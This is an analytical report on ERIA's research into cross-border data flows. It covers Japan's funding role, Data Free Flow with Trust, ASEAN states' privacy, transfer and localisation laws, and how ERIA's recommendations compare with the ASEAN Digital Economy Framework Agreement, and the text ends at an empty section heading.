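# ERIA on Cross-Border Data Flows, Data Governance and Data Free Flow with Trust

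## ERIA, Data Free Flow with Trust and the legal ways to move data abroad

The Economic Research Institute for ASEAN and East Asia (ERIA) is an international policy research body in Jakarta. It advises the governments of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and six of their neighbours on trade, energy, health and the digital economy. Its papers on the rules for sending data between countries build on Data Free Flow with Trust (DFFT), Japan's 2019 proposal that data should cross borders freely where privacy, security and intellectual property are protected.

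The legal ways to move data abroad depend largely on whether the data is personal. Personal data is data about an identified or identifiable person, such as a customer's address or a patient's scan. Non-personal data is everything else, such as shipping schedules, readings from factory machines and most research measurements. The distinction is not always clear, because a file without names may still contain enough detail to identify someone.

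Data localisation is a legal duty to store or process data inside the country. A mild version lets a company send a copy abroad if it keeps one at home, while a strict version bars the data from leaving. Interoperability is the ability of different national data laws to work together without becoming the same. In *Future of Data Governance in Asia*, ERIA's policy brief on DFFT, Oikawa (2024) prefers interoperability to uniform law because he thinks the world is unlikely to agree on one set of data rules. For example, two countries might disagree about how long a shop may keep a customer's record but still accept the same privacy certificate.

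### An adviser with one main funder

Japan's trade minister, Toshihiro Nikai, proposed the idea for ERIA to ASEAN's economic ministers on 23 August 2006, according to ERIA's *History*. He wanted an East Asian version of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Paris-based body that researches policy for its mostly rich members, and pledged more than 10 billion yen over ten years. Prime Minister Shinzo Abe made the formal proposal in January 2007, and the leaders of the East Asia Summit, which brings ASEAN together with its partners, agreed to it that November.

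ERIA opened in June 2008. Its then executive director, Nishimura, wrote in *The ERIA Story* that its mandate was to research economic integration, development gaps and sustainable growth, and to turn the results into recommendations that ministers could act on. It also had to train officials and give policymakers a place to talk.

A Governing Board oversees ERIA's management and approves its budget. Its members are the ASEAN Secretary-General and representatives of 16 countries: ten ASEAN states plus Australia, China, India, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea (ERIA, 2025). The board last met on 23 June 2026. In *Welcoming Remarks by the Secretary-General of ASEAN*, given at that meeting, Kao (2026) recalled ERIA's founding premise that good regional policy depends in large part on good analysis.

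Japan is one of sixteen countries on ERIA's board but has a much larger role in its budget, though outsiders cannot say exactly how large. Nishimura calls Japan "the main financial contributor" and names Australia, India, New Zealand and the ASEAN states as further funders, but gives no percentages. For fiscal 2007, before ERIA's formal launch, Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs recorded a Japanese share of 100%, or 1.5 billion yen. In a later sheet with figures for 2017 and 2018, the ministry left the share blank and explained that ERIA reports its finances to Japan but does not publish them.

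The sums that funders have announced show the rough scale of ERIA's funding. India promised 1 million US dollars over ten years (ERIA, 2009), about a hundredth of Nikai's pledge at the exchange rate of the time. For fiscal 2024, Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) requested 1 billion yen for ERIA's general work in a budget sheet titled *東アジア経済統合研究協力事業費*. Three more sheets, all titled *東アジア経済統合研究協力拠出金*, added 450 million yen for METI's energy projects, 180 million for its fuel-supply studies and 100 million from its patent office. The requests total 1.73 billion yen.

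In its general sheet, METI states that the goal of its funding is to deepen regional integration in a form desirable for Japan. In its fuel sheet, it sets a target for ERIA to publish every energy study that Japan proposes, so as to spread Japanese energy policy across East Asia. ERIA's president, Tetsuya Watanabe, worked at METI for more than 30 years, according to *ASEAN*, Gopal's (2025) interview with him. Charoensri, in *East Asia Community under ERIA*, argues that Japan can use ERIA to steer regional development towards its own interests.

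DFFT is the policy of ERIA's main funder, so ERIA's support for the idea is weaker evidence than the same support from a body with no such tie. This holds even though none of the budget sheets deals with data and METI's aims are not the board's.

ERIA's papers are not binding. Oikawa's brief carries a notice that its opinions are the author's and do not represent the official views of Japan or the ASEAN states, and a second notice distances ERIA's board from the findings. The institute has influence when officials choose to use its work. According to Nishimura, ASEAN drew on an ERIA project when it wrote its economic blueprint for 2025.

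### Data Free Flow with Trust, 2019 to 2026

Abe, who had proposed ERIA to the region's leaders in 2007, also launched Data Free Flow with Trust (DFFT). In January 2019 he told the World Economic Forum that governments should safeguard personal and sensitive data while letting non-personal, anonymous data move across borders. He wanted talks on data rules, called the "Osaka Track", to take place inside the World Trade Organization. Oikawa recounts that the G20 leaders took up the term DFFT in Osaka that June. They added that countries must respect domestic and international legal frameworks, which left every government free to keep its own law.

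OECD's *Fostering cross-border data flows with trust* describes the aim as moving data across borders with "the desired oversight and protection" on arrival. This is difficult because governments want different kinds of oversight and protection. Most of the diplomacy since 2019 has gone into finding out what they could all accept.

The G7 did most of this work. Its 2021 roadmap covered data localisation, cooperation between regulators, government access to data, and data sharing in priority sectors. The action plan of May 2022 called for research on what localisation costs small firms, and for a search for common elements in national laws that could later support interoperability. Indonesia, which chaired the G20 that year, proposed lawfulness, fairness and transparency as principles for DFFT. Oikawa presents these three as a foundation for the later work, but the ministers' text he quotes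 only "notes" that they were discussed, which is diplomatic wording well short of adoption.

In April 2023 the G7 ministers endorsed the Institutional Arrangement for Partnership as a permanent home for the work at the OECD. Japan's former digital minister Kono (2025), in *Data Free Flow With Trust*, says it was needed because technical experts had to take part alongside policymakers and regulators, and because a forum that met only occasionally could not keep up with the technology. The Digital Agency's *第3回国際データガバナンスアドバイザリー委員会 資料* (2026), papers for a Japanese government committee, trace the arrangement's start to an OECD meeting in December 2023.

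In 2026 DFFT is an active programme without a settled result. Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (2026), describes it as a "whole-of-government effort", and an expert community at the OECD is working on practical proposals. However, the Digital Agency's *データセキュリティワーキンググループとりまとめ概要* (2026), a working group's summary, reports that moves to restrict cross-border transfers are increasing worldwide. A policy paper from the Global Solutions Initiative (2026) finds that the "trust" half of DFFT remains difficult to put into practice despite the G7's backing. The G7 data protection authorities say that they cannot solve the problem alone.

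### How ERIA came to the subject

ERIA had touched on data flows before 2024. In *ASEAN's Digital Integration*, Isono and Prilliadi (2023) reviewed more than 70 ASEAN agreements, plans and declarations on digital matters, including data localisation and cross-border flows. Their history covers ASEAN's digital policy as a whole, however, and data is one of its topics.

On 3 February 2024, Singapore's communications minister, Josephine Teo, and Kono, then still in office, chaired a ministerial session in Singapore on the future of data governance in Asia. The participants came from the annual meeting of ASEAN's digital ministers. ERIA prepared Oikawa's brief to support the session and published it that July. According to ERIA (2024), Tetsuya Watanabe told the session that DFFT would help connect the region's supply chains, warned of the gap in digital readiness between small and large firms,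 and offered ERIA as a "knowledge partner" for a treaty that ASEAN was then negotiating.

That treaty is the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA), which Ariffin (2026), in *ASEAN members sign digital economic framework agreement*, describes as the first region-wide, legally binding agreement of its kind. ASEAN's members signed it in Manila on 14 November 2026 (Cepeda, 2026, *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*). It is due to enter into force 180 days after signing (Ranosa-Joshi, 2026, *Asean’s economic agenda gets big push as ministers seal concrete outcomes*), or mid-May 2027.

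ERIA's main publications on data are these:

- July 2024: Keita Oikawa's policy brief on DFFT in Asia.
- 28 January 2025: a survey of data law in ten ASEAN states, by Shota Watanabe, Ema Ogura and Oikawa.
- 10 July 2025: Oikawa (2025), in *ASEAN Data Governance*, a report he edited on what DEFA should contain.

Oikawa contributed to all three, so they develop one argument over a year and should not count as three separate confirmations of it.

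### Sending one customer record from country A to country B

Suppose an online furniture shop in country A hires a support centre in country B to handle complaints. The centre needs the customer's record, which contains her name, address, telephone number and past orders. The shop must first have a legal basis for handling the record, meaning a ground that A's law accepts, such as her consent or the contract to deliver her sofa. Sending the record abroad usually requires a further justification, called a transfer tool.

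ASEAN stated the principle in a non-binding 2016 framework. According to Oikawa's summary, a company should obtain the person's consent before a transfer or ensure that the data will be adequately protected. National laws permit different tools for this, but four appear repeatedly.

To rely on consent, the shop tells the customer that her record will go to B and why, and waits for her to agree. A new customer may only need to tick one extra box on the order form, but for 200,000 existing customers the shop has to run a mailing campaign and then exclude everyone who refused or didn't answer from the transfer. The larger weakness is that her consent adds no protection in B. She accepts a risk she can hardly judge, and if the centre leaks her record, the consent itself gives her no remedy there.

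With an adequacy decision, the government of A, rather than the company, examines B's law and finds that it protects personal data well enough. The shop then checks that the decision covers the recipient and the type of data, and sends the record without signing a special contract or asking the customer. The European Union and Brazil adopted such decisions for each other in January 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU-Brazil partnership promises secure data transfers but raises key questions*.

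An adequacy decision is the easiest route for the shop, when one exists. But a company can't order one, and a government has to assess its partners country by country. A can assess B only once B has a data protection law and a regulator able to enforce it. A's decision covers only records going from A to B, so B would have to make its own decision to cover records going the other way.

Where governments have not acted, a company can use a contract to protect the data it sends abroad. Model contractual clauses are standard terms that bind the sender and the receiver. ASEAN endorsed its own set in January 2021. The shop and the support centre put the clauses into their agreement, fill in which data will move and for what purpose, and sign. If the centre then uses the customer's number for advertising, the shop can enforce the contract. Oikawa expects the standard wording to save time and money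 in negotiation, especially for small firms.

A contract is limited because it binds only those who sign it. If B's law obliges the centre to hand over records to the police or security services, no clause in the contract can overrule that law. Enforcing the contract may mean suing in a foreign court over a sum too small to justify a lawsuit. The shop also has to repeat the process with every new recipient and make sure that the centre passes the same duties on to any subcontractor in a country C.

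Certification under the Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR) covers a company rather than a single deal. The leaders of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of Pacific Rim economies, endorsed the system in 2011. An approved certifier compares a company's privacy practices with a common standard. If A's law accepts the certificate as a ground for transfer, the shop checks that the support centre holds a valid one covering this kind of processing, and then sends the record. The centre can use the same certificate with other clients.

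When Oikawa wrote, nine economies took part in CBPR, including Japan, Singapore and the Philippines. Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar are not members of APEC, and the nine founded the Global CBPR Forum in 2022 to open the system to countries like these. Even with wider membership, CBPR would not replace domestic law, so if A demands more than the CBPR baseline, the shop must meet those demands too. A small support centre must also decide whether the audit is worth the price.

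None of the four tools helps under a strict localisation law, because the shop may not let the record leave A even with a valid certificate or a signed contract. The shop also has to find out separately which tools A recognises. If it has customers in ten countries, it has to check the rules in each one and keep checking as the laws change. In the consultations behind OECD's *Moving forward on data free flow with trust*, businesses asked for coherent, transparent and predictable rules, and reported that they could not yet make the existing frameworks work worldwide.

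## What ERIA found in Southeast Asia's data laws

In *Current Status of ASEAN Data Governance and Its Implications*, published by ERIA in January 2025, Watanabe, Ogura and Oikawa (2025) compared the data laws of ten ASEAN states. Eight of their ten tables cover the rules inside each country, and two cover sending data abroad. They judged the laws by their effect on companies that do business in several ASEAN countries. Watanabe and Ogura work for Nomura Research Institute, a Japanese consultancy.

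ERIA's general finding that the ten countries' rules differ a great deal agrees with other research. However, its account of Viet Nam's transfer rules matches an early draft rather than the decree that took effect, and its account of Malaysia's rules was out of date within months.

### Rules inside each country

Watanabe and colleagues counted seven states with a comprehensive privacy law, meaning one that covers every industry, but noted that Brunei's law had passed and was not yet in effect. The OECD's *Maximising the benefits of cross-border data flow regulation*, which describes the laws of December 2025, also counts seven, including Brunei. If ERIA counted the same seven, only six of the laws were in force in January 2025. The three states without a comprehensive law are Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar. In such states, a bank's customers may have legal protection while a shop's customers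 have none.

The countries' laws also differ on when a company may handle personal data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a model for many of these laws, accepts six legal bases: consent, a contract with the person, a legal duty, protecting someone's life, the public interest, and the company's own "legitimate interests", such as preventing fraud. According to Watanabe and colleagues, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand widely recognise these six. Myanmar recognises only consent. Brunei, unusually, also lets a company use data for a new purpose if it assesses the possible harm and tells the person about the purpose, and the person does not opt out in time.

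Liu, Sengstschmid and Ge (2023), in *Facilitating Data Flows Across ASEAN*, read Malaysia's law differently and found that it does not include public interest or legitimate interests as grounds for processing personal data. On their reading, a company that checks orders for fraud in Singapore without asking customers may need customers' consent to do the same in Malaysia.

People's rights over their data vary too. The states with comprehensive laws all grant a right of access, which lets a person ask a company for a copy of the data it holds about her, but they have no other right in common. Indonesia, the Philippines, Thailand and Viet Nam also let her correct or delete the data, stop its use or take it to another company. If her data goes to a country with no right of deletion, she may lose that right in practice unless the sender writes it into the contract with the recipient.

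Even the definition of sensitive data differs between countries. When Liu and colleagues compared the definitions in 2023, Thailand and Viet Nam treated ethnicity and sexual orientation as sensitive but Malaysia did not, and only Viet Nam treated a person's location and finances as sensitive. Indonesia did not accept consent given only in English.

All ten states apply some of their data rules to companies abroad, and all ten require companies to report data breaches, though the deadlines differ. Cambodia and Indonesia also require companies in every industry to register with a regulator, while Malaysia requires this only in designated industries. Watanabe and colleagues think registration achieves little and would prefer that companies assess the risks of their own data use.

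All ten governments can obtain data that companies hold. In Indonesia, for example, the communications ministry can ask private online operators, including foreign ones, for access to their systems and to personal and non-personal data. Watanabe and colleagues found no explicit safeguards comparable to those in the EU and the United States, and they warn that companies may see such access as close to industrial espionage.

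This is the survey's most serious charge, but it has little support. The survey discusses only the Indonesian regulation in any detail, and it does not consider whether criminal procedure or constitutional law limits what officials may demand. The Asian Business Law Institute (2025) has since compiled the legal provisions on government access in selected ASEAN states, and ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed its work in January 2026.

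For non-personal data, Watanabe and colleagues prefer narrow laws to broad ones, arguing that a broad law can make companies spend money guarding data that hardly matters to them. Laos protects trade secrets and national security data across all industries, whereas Thailand's Trade Secret Act covers only information that is commercially valuable because it is confidential.

### A sale to a customer in a consent-only country

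Watanabe and colleagues illustrate the problem of legal bases with an online shop that uses a customer's address and telephone number to deliver her order. Suppose the shop sells furniture in a country that accepts "fulfilling a contract" as a legal basis. When a local customer buys a sofa, the shop can give the driver her address without separate consent, because it can't deliver the sofa otherwise.

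The shop then starts selling to a country that accepts only consent. If that country's law applies to foreign sellers, the same step is unlawful there, even though the customer has ordered a sofa. The shop has to tell her how it will use her details, add a consent request to the checkout page, keep proof of her answer and rewrite its privacy policy. It also needs a plan for customers who withdraw consent while the sofa is being delivered.

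This exact case is probably rare, because Myanmar is the only country in the survey that accepts consent alone, and its rule applies only in industries that have their own data laws. Viet Nam makes consent the default but also accepts a contract as a basis for using personal data, according to *Making Sense of Vietnam's Latest Data Protection and Governance Regime* (Shivhare, Lee and Paulger, 2025). The shop could therefore deliver a sofa in Hanoi without separate consent, but it would need the customer's consent to send her advertisements.

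### Rules for sending data abroad

Watanabe and colleagues write that all ten states regulate transfers of personal data, generally by banning them unless the destination has adequate protection or the company uses an approved tool. The OECD, however, finds no transfer rules in Myanmar and only partial coverage in Cambodia and Laos. The findings probably differ because ERIA also counted rules for single industries, such as Cambodia's limits on sending credit records abroad.

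According to Watanabe and colleagues, a company in Malaysia needed both an adequacy decision from the data protection authority and approval from the communications regulator to send data abroad. But according to the OECD, the old law required a minister to approve destination countries, and the government apparently never published a list, so no country ever had official approval.

Since June 2025, Malaysian companies have been able to judge for themselves whether the destination country protects data to a comparable level. Government guidelines also let them use ASEAN's model clauses or the EU's equivalent. This change comes from a 2024 amendment. Watanabe and colleagues cite the amendment when they discuss data breaches, but they describe only the old transfer rule.

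Watanabe and colleagues' account of Viet Nam needs a larger correction. They report that a company could send personal data abroad only if the destination had adequate protection, the person consented, the company stored the original data in Viet Nam, and a Personal Data Protection Commission gave written approval.

The law firm Tilleke & Gibbins (2021) and the legal publisher Conventus Law (2021) listed the same four conditions, but they were describing a draft decree. The government published that draft in February 2021 and revised it several times before issuing the final Decree 13 in April 2023 (Hille, *Vietnam's Personal Data Protection Decree*). Trinh also found significant changes between the draft and the final decree (*New Decree on Protection of Personal Data in Vietnam*).

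The final decree required a company to prepare an impact assessment, a file describing the transfer and its risks, and to notify the Ministry of Public Security after sending the data. The ministry could then stop further transfers, for instance on national security grounds. The ERIA survey cites a 2023 paper by Liu and colleagues that described the impact assessments.

The final decree still worried companies. Jeth Lee, a legal affairs head at Microsoft, told Liu and colleagues that most companies might wait for a sign that the ministry had no objection. Having to notify the ministry would then be much like having to ask its permission.

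A new Vietnamese law replaced Decree 13 on 1 January 2026 and kept the impact assessment as the only transfer route. The Government of Vietnam's *Decree 356/2025/ND-CP implementation of Law on Personal Data Protection* (2025) gives the details. A company has 60 days after it starts sending data to file its assessment. Officials then have 15 days to pass or fail it, and they can suspend transfers that threaten defence or national security. Shivhare and colleagues report that breaking the transfer rules can cost a company up to 5% of its previous year's turnover.

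A company need not file an assessment for many ordinary transfers abroad, such as those for a payment, a shipment or a hotel booking. Start-ups and small companies are exempt for five years and the very smallest permanently, unless they handle sensitive data, sell data-processing services or hold data on at least 100,000 people. A large furniture shop could send an address to a foreign shipping firm without filing. It would probably have to file before long if it sent complaint records to a support centre abroad, because handling complaints is not an exempt purpose.

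These rules are looser than the ones ERIA described, but companies are struggling to comply. In Index.vn's *Less than 20 percent of cross-border personal data impact assessments meet standards* (2026), Vietnamese regulators report that most of the assessment files they receive do not meet the standards.

Viet Nam also has a Data Law, in force since July 2025, which covers both personal and non-personal data. Companies need a ministry's approval to send "core" data abroad, and the OECD considers the law's definition of "core" broad. Shivhare and colleagues think it is still unclear how this law and the privacy law apply together when a file falls under both.

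The table below gives the OECD's account of the general position in the ten countries in December 2025. The entry for Viet Nam is instead based on Shivhare and colleagues and the law of January 2026.

| Country | Main law | Condition for sending personal data abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Brunei | Order of January 2025 | Comparable protection, but the regulator can exempt single companies |
| Cambodia | Draft privacy law only | No specific rule yet |
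| Indonesia | Law of 2022, in effect since October 2024 | Adequate protection, binding safeguards or consent; detailed rules still missing |
| Laos | Electronic data law of 2017 | No defined safeguards |
| Malaysia | Privacy act, amended in 2024 | Company's own judgement that protection is comparable, or safeguards such as contracts |
| Myanmar | None | None |
| Philippines | Privacy act of 2012 | Contract or similar means of comparable protection |
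| Singapore | Privacy act of 2012 | Binding duties that match Singapore's standard |
| Thailand | Privacy act of 2019 | Adequacy decision, approved clauses or certification |
| Viet Nam | Privacy law in effect since January 2026 | Impact assessment filed with the Ministry of Public Security |

The OECD considers Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand to be in line with DFFT because their conditions are known in advance. It places Brunei, Indonesia and Viet Nam in a more restrictive group where officials decide case by case.

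Indonesia may not belong in that group. Liu and colleagues expected its 2022 law to move it towards the more open countries, and the OECD itself notes that the old duty to coordinate each transfer with a minister has most likely lapsed. But the government hasn't yet said which countries or safeguards qualify, so companies can't be sure that a transfer is lawful.

### How much data must stay at home

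Watanabe and colleagues found localisation rules in four states. They report that Viet Nam has required domestic and foreign companies that provide online services to store user data inside the country since October 2022. Liu and colleagues describe a narrower rule that applies to all local companies, but to foreign companies only in ten industries and only when the Ministry of Public Security requests it. The new privacy law did not remove this requirement.

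The OECD counts seven states with at least one localisation measure, but the Philippines and Thailand have only draft measures, and Singapore's is a mild rule on business records. Without those three, the count is also four.

The number of measures in the region rose from two in 2012 to twelve in 2023. Ten of the twelve are strict, allowing at most case-by-case exceptions. The strict measures mostly target particular sectors, especially government and cloud computing. Indonesia has five of the strict measures, including rules for banks and insurers.

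### What the differences cost companies

Watanabe and colleagues infer three costs from their comparison:

- Opaque rules: no single service compares the ten countries' laws, so companies must search ministry websites in several languages or pay advisers.
- Uneven protection: data that moves to a country with weak rules is more likely to leak or be misused, and companies may avoid countries where officials have wide access to it.
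- Compliance burden: localisation and extra transfer conditions force companies to pay for local servers, paperwork and legal advice.

Some countries would need more regulation to make protection more even, while others would need less to reduce the compliance burden. To follow this advice, a government would need to know which of its rules cost more than they are worth. The survey can't show this because it reviewed laws without measuring their costs.

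An industry survey comes closer to companies' experience, but it has its own problems. The Singapore Fintech Association's *Data Without Borders* (2025) surveyed 109 organisations between November 2024 and March 2025, and a privacy lawyer at Mastercard guided the work. Of the respondents, 73% said strict transfer rules would raise operating costs, 61% said the rules would reduce revenue, and 70% said the rules would make it harder to enter new markets.

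These figures measure what companies expect, so the Singapore Fintech Association overstates them by calling the harms "current realities". Financial firms, which would gain from looser rules, made up 82% of the sample. About two-thirds of the respondents had at least 200 employees, so the results provide little evidence about the small firms that ERIA worries about most.

The answers about current practice are more useful. Although 58% of respondents relied on contracts to send data abroad, only 13% used ASEAN's model clauses. Legal uncertainty may partly explain the gap. Liu and colleagues found in 2023 that Singapore was the only ASEAN state that had published official guidance on adapting the clauses to its law.

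Liu and colleagues also draw on an interview with Desmond Chow, whose consultancy helps small firms comply with Singapore's privacy law. Many of these firms cannot afford a dedicated data protection officer, so a manager from another department does the job, often without enough training. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it is a heavier burden on a firm with ten employees than on one with a thousand.

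The available cost figures are rough or come from outside the region. Liu and colleagues estimate that a new data centre in Viet Nam costs around 500,000 US dollars a year to maintain, but they don't explain the estimate. The Singapore Fintech Association cites an international business survey by the OECD and the World Trade Organization in which local storage rules combined with transfer limits raised data management costs by 16% to 55%.

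The OECD reports an estimate that global exports would rise by 3.6% and global GDP by 1.8% if every country allowed data to flow with safeguards. The same research links both restrictive rules and the absence of any rules to economic losses. This gives some support to ERIA's concerns about excessive regulation and weak protection, but it does not show how large either problem is in Southeast Asia.

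## What ERIA recommended and what the ASEAN treaty did with it

Watanabe and colleagues propose a remedy for each of the three problems they found. A public database would make the rules more transparent, and minimum privacy standards in DEFA would make protection more even. Tighter limits on data localisation and wider recognition of transfer tools would reduce the compliance burden. Oikawa's 2024 brief had already proposed the database, along with wider CBPR membership and joint testing of privacy technology.

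ASEAN's members have since signed DEFA, but the text does not appear to be public. Outsiders therefore can't yet tell how much of ERIA's advice the treaty contains.

### A public database of data rules

ERIA calls its proposed database the ASEAN Data Governance Hub. A company planning to expand abroad could use it to read the other country's rules in plain language and compare them with the rules at home. Officials could check whether a neighbouring country achieves the same aim with a lighter rule.

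Watanabe and colleagues considered three ways of running it:

- The operator does all the research. This does not depend on governments, but the entries may be inaccurate.
- Each government supplies its own entries. They should be accurate, but some governments may lack the staff or the will to keep them current.
- Law firms or other independent bodies in each country do the research. This also avoids depending on governments, with the same risk of errors.

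They find the second option the most promising of the three but think a combination may work best. The operator or the law firms would write the first version, using software that monitors legal changes, and each government would then correct it. Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks digital regulation, already combines automatic alerts with checks by its staff.

ERIA's mistake about Viet Nam's transfer rules shows why the government check matters, since the survey presents its findings as a first step towards the database.

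However, ERIA cannot make governments do the checking. Watanabe and colleagues want DEFA to include a mechanism for regular updates, and they warn that the World Trade Organization (WTO) has had trouble getting its members to report their subsidies. They call that reporting voluntary, but the WTO's subsidy agreement requires it, so even a treaty duty might not keep the hub current.

ERIA was developing a prototype of the hub in July 2024 and had a mock-up by January 2025. In July 2025 Oikawa still called the hub "proposed", although by then he had decided that its operator would lead the research with help from governments. It is unclear whether ERIA has since opened the hub to the public.

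### Wider use of certificates and model clauses

In his 2024 brief, Oikawa wanted Japan and ASEAN to promote CBPR together until every ASEAN state had joined. By January 2025 ERIA had shifted its emphasis to ASEAN's model contractual clauses, which Watanabe and colleagues say only Singapore and Thailand had introduced.

ERIA recommended that every government state in its law or official guidelines that the clauses are a valid ground for sending data abroad. Where national versions differ, governments should publish the differences. A furniture shop that already uses the clauses in Thailand could then see what it must add to them before it sends records from Indonesia.

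Some governments could do this quickly, as Malaysia has since done through guidelines. Viet Nam would probably have to change its privacy law, which accepts only impact assessments.

Graham Greenleaf, an Australian scholar of privacy law, has long objected that CBPR requires less of companies than many national privacy laws. If a country accepts a CBPR certificate as a ground for transfer, its citizens' data may go to a company that meets only the lower standard. The same objection applies to the OECD's preference for laws in line with DFFT, because a company can know the conditions for a transfer in advance even if those conditions protect customers poorly.

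CBPR leaves domestic law in place, so a government can accept the certificate and still require extra contract terms for sensitive data. But each extra condition reduces the savings that make certification attractive to companies.

### Joint tests of privacy technology

Privacy-enhancing technologies are techniques such as anonymisation that let people use data while revealing less of it. Oikawa proposes that several countries test them together in a regulatory sandbox, a trial that regulators supervise. The countries would agree on common checkpoints so that a company would not have to repeat the whole test in each country.

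Suppose the furniture shop wants to study complaints from two countries. It deletes the customers' names and replaces their addresses with postal districts. One regulator considers the file anonymous, while the other thinks an unusual order could still identify a customer in a small district. In a joint sandbox, both regulators would use the same method to try to identify customers from the file. The shop would find out before launch whether it needed a transfer tool.

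The sandbox is the least developed of ERIA's proposals. The brief does not explain who would pay for it or whether regulators would have to accept its results. ERIA's January 2025 recommendations do not include the sandbox.

### Minimum privacy standards and government access

Watanabe and colleagues want DEFA to set minimum standards based on the OECD's privacy guidelines. These include collecting no more data than necessary, stating why it is collected, keeping it secure and letting people see their own records. ASEAN's non-binding 2016 framework already follows the guidelines. Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar, which have no comprehensive privacy law, would probably have to change the most.

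The proposal leaves out a duty to appoint a data protection officer and a right to take one's data to another company, because ASEAN's members do not agree on them.

Watanabe and colleagues cite the CPTPP as a precedent, but they overstate it by saying that it requires national laws to comply with the OECD guidelines. The treaty requires each member to have a legal framework for protecting personal information, but members only "should take into account" international guidelines. Their other precedent, the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, whose parties include Singapore and Chile, is more useful because it lists the principles that a privacy law should contain.

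ERIA's position on government access to data changed during 2025. In January, Watanabe and colleagues wanted DEFA to draw on the OECD's 2022 principles for government access to personal data held by companies. They left non-personal data for later because the principles do not cover it, even though one of their main concerns was that officials could obtain companies' trade secrets.

In July, Oikawa recommended that DEFA address access to "both personal and non-personal data". This extends the proposal to trade secrets, but "address" could mean anything from setting a strict limit to merely mentioning the issue.

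The treaty language that ERIA offers as a model does little more than mention government access. Watanabe and colleagues quote a clause from the trade agreement between the EU and Japan in which the parties recognise that high standards on government access "contribute to trust in the digital economy". A government could sign this and go on demanding the same records as before. Elsewhere in the paper, Watanabe and colleagues suggest a firmer measure, limiting disclosure to essential purposes, such as a search warrant.

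### Who decides whether a localisation rule is necessary

ERIA wants DEFA to match the CPTPP on localisation. Brunei, Malaysia, Singapore and Viet Nam belong to the CPTPP, while all ten states in ERIA's survey belong to the looser RCEP.

Both treaties start from the rule that a member may not require companies to use or place computing facilities on its territory as a condition of doing business there. Both allow exceptions for legitimate public policy objectives, such as preventing tax evasion, but forbid governments to use these exceptions for arbitrary discrimination or as disguised trade barriers.

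RCEP and the CPTPP differ in who judges whether an exception is justified. RCEP allows any measure that a state "considers necessary" for its objective. The CPTPP forbids restrictions "greater than are required to achieve the objective", a standard that other members can test against the facts. RCEP has a separate exception for essential security interests, and other members may not dispute its use.

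A government might order banks to keep customers' records on domestic servers so that supervisors can inspect them quickly. This example assumes for now that both rules apply to banks.

Under RCEP's wording, the government only has to consider domestic data storage necessary for supervision. Another member could object if the order covered only foreign banks, since that might be arbitrary discrimination. Showing that a lighter rule would work equally well would not help its case.

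Under the CPTPP's wording, the storage order would not be justified if a less restrictive rule worked equally well. Watanabe and colleagues describe one such rule, which lets a company store data overseas if it can produce the data on time, for instance because its local office has access to the cloud. If supervisors could open every account from that office within minutes, the storage order would restrict banks more than supervision required.

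The government might still win if remote access were unreliable. A foreign parent bank could collapse, or a court abroad could freeze its servers, just when supervisors needed the records. That risk might justify requiring the bank to keep a current copy at home, but hardly a ban on keeping a second copy abroad.

Neither rule applies to banks, because both treaties exclude financial institutions from the companies that these articles protect and deal with them in separate provisions on financial services. If DEFA copied the CPTPP article together with its definitions, the article would probably not cover Indonesia's localisation rules for banks. Yet Watanabe and colleagues name finance as a sector in which ASEAN's members need to reconcile their localisation rules.

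Stricter wording also does not remove a localisation rule by itself. Viet Nam belongs to the CPTPP but still requires local companies to store user data in the country. Another member would have to challenge the rule and show that a less restrictive one was enough. RCEP members cannot bring such a challenge, because they cannot take disputes about the e-commerce chapter to a panel.

### What is known about DEFA

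ASEAN's members began negotiating DEFA in September 2023, with data flows and data protection as one of nine topics. ASEAN (2025) announced the "substantial conclusion" of the talks on 24 October 2025. Reaching that point took 14 rounds, according to Japan's trade promotion agency (JETRO, 2025). Negotiators kept working on the text, and senior officials announced the final conclusion on 29 May 2026.

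Eleven members signed that November. The treaty is due to take effect about six months after signing, whereas JETRO had expected 12 to 18 months. The Philippines may need more time because, as one of its trade officials told BusinessWorld, DEFA "will have to be ratified" there.

DEFA replaces the 2019 ASEAN agreement on e-commerce, which did little to restrict localisation. In 2019, members agreed not to require local computing facilities, but this commitment was subject to their own laws and regulations, so a state with a localisation law could keep it.

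ASEAN's members had also accepted binding rules on data, with wide exceptions, in their upgraded trade agreement with Australia and New Zealand. ASEAN's *Chapter 10 E-Commerce* (2024) has one article on the location of computing facilities and another on cross-border transfers. The chapter does not cover government procurement or, with one exception, information that governments hold. Both articles also exempt some measures that depart from the agreement's services and investment chapters.

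techUK, a British technology trade association, expects DEFA to ban "unnecessary" localisation rather than all localisation. It also expects members to set up mutual recognition for their data protection rules. Its *ASEAN concludes the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA)* is the best public indication of the treaty's localisation rule, but techUK wrote it before the text was public.

| ERIA's proposal | What is known about DEFA |
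|---|---|
| Public database of data rules | Not known |
| Recognition of transfer tools | techUK expects mutual recognition in data protection |
| Joint sandboxes for privacy technology | Not known |
| Minimum privacy standards | Cepeda reports stronger cooperation on data protection |
| Limits on government access | Not known |
| CPTPP-level limits on localisation | techUK expects a ban on "unnecessary" localisation |

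RCEP and the CPTPP differ on whether each state decides for itself what is necessary or other members can challenge its decision. The word "unnecessary" in DEFA does not settle this. DEFA adds little to RCEP if each state decides for itself, but it gives ERIA much of what it asked for if other members can challenge the decision.

Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, told reporters after the signing that countries that are ready can start particular projects and others can join later. Cepeda reports that Gan's examples included data flows in single sectors, subject to safeguards for privacy, business confidentiality and national security.

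This flexibility makes sense for projects that need expensive systems or trained staff. It would fit badly with ERIA's minimum privacy standards, because a minimum that some members can postpone does not protect data sent to them. Gan spoke of specific initiatives, so the flexibility may not extend to the treaty's basic duties. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *What ASEAN's New Digital Architecture Means for Canada* predicts uneven implementation in any case, because members' rules differ most in the areas that matter most to Canadian companies.

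Even a close match between DEFA and ERIA's advice would be weak evidence of ERIA's influence. Governments had been negotiating for 16 months when ERIA published its January 2025 paper, and four of them already knew the CPTPP's wording because they were bound by it.

### Trusted data corridors

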